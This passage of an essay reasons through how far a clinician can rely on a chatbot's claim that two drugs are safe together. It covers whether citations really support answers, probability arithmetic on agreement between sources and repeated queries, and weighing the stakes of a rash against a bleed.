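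Six people are too few to show much, and the figures are odd. Combined with the overall acceptance rates, they imply that when participants didn't open the source, they accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a matching one. Sohn and colleagues also don't report how many accepted answers were right, and the two larger studies measured trust, so none of the three shows whether citations or expressions of doubt help people form more true beliefs.

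### Why a citation is not yet support

If the model had cited a page for its yes, the page would support the answer only if it existed, reported that these two drugs are safe together, and was trustworthy, up to date and applicable to this patient's dose and condition. The clinician can't tell any of this from a link. Sohn and colleagues cite research in which about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations didn't support its answers. Even when all the sources are real, an answer may misrepresent them, as No5 points out about legal cases.

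A relevant citation may also have played no part in producing the answer. To get their valid citations, Ding and colleagues had GPT-4 write an answer and then searched the web for pages relevant to it. Participants trusted the answers more because of pages that the model had not used to write them.

If the clinician reads the page that the model cited and it clearly supports the model's answer that the two drugs are safe together, she can believe this because of the page, however the model reached its answer. But she should still ask how the model chose the page. If it produced its answer first and then searched for support, it might have passed over other pages with warnings. She would do better to look up the two drugs herself in a reference work that the hospital has approved.

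### How much is agreement worth?

Suppose that an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the clinician consults a second source that is also right 95% of the time. The two sources make their mistakes independently, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer half the time. The chance that both are right is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The chance that they agree on a wrong answer is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00125. If they agree, the chance that they are wrong is therefore

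0.00125 / (0.9025 + 0.00125) ≈ 0.0014,

or about 0.14%. The clinician's question has only one wrong answer, so two mistaken sources would always agree. Her risk would be about 0.28%, which is still very low.

Asking the same model again helps much less. If the model repeats its wrong answers 90% of the time and its right answers 98% of the time, the chance that a repeated answer is wrong is

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 0.046,

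or 4.6%, hardly better than the original 5%. She learns more if the answer changes. The chance that the first answer was wrong then rises to about 21%.

Two sources can make the same mistakes even if neither copied from the other. Suppose that both are always right about 90% of drug pairs, but right only half the time about the other 10%, which are hard. Each is right 95% of the time overall. They will both be right about 92.5% of pairs and both wrong about 2.5%, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 2.6%, roughly nine times as high as if their mistakes were fully independent. The risk could easily be higher with a second chatbot trained on much the same text, because it may have learned the same errors.

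### The clinician's decision

The clinician should start with the model's record on this kind of question, so that she can weigh its reliability against the stakes. If the hospital has found that the model's yes is right for 95% of drug pairs like hers, she should use that figure instead of the model's 97%. If the hospital has no such record, or one of the drugs is new, she should treat the yes as a suggestion and look for a better source.

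She should then consider the stakes. On the earlier figures, she needs a probability of at least 80% that the drugs are safe if the worst risk is a rash, and at least 99% if it is a bleed. The record is good enough to justify relying on the answer if the worst risk is a rash, but not if it is a bleed.

Next she should weigh the benefit of a check against its drawbacks. Suppose she can consult an independent database that is right 95% of the time, and she will prescribe only if it agrees with the model. If we again count the second drug's benefit as 1, the loss from a rash as 4 and the loss from a bleed as 99, the check is worth about 0.14 when the risk is a rash and 0.66 when it is a bleed. A lookup that takes a minute is worth doing in both cases. If the check would cause a delay whose harm to the patient is 0.3 on the same scale, she should do it only when he risks a bleed.

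Those values hold only if the database's mistakes are independent of the model's. Asking the model again would leave a risk of 4.6%, far above the 1% she can accept for a bleed. Using two separate sources that are both less reliable on the same drug pairs would leave a risk of 2.6%, which is still too high. For an unusual combination she needs a different kind of check, such as asking a pharmacist who can work through how the body handles the two drugs.

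If she can't get a good check in the few minutes she has, she should look for a decision she can reverse. She can usually add the second drug tomorrow, but she may not be able to undo the harm from a bleed. If the patient needs the drug today, she might be able to prescribe it and monitor him closely. Monitoring that prevented nine-tenths of the harm would reduce the loss from 99 to 9.9 and the required probability to about 91%, so the model's 95% record would be enough. But if the first sign of trouble would be a serious bleed, monitoring would come too late, and she should not prescribe the drug based on the model's answer alone.
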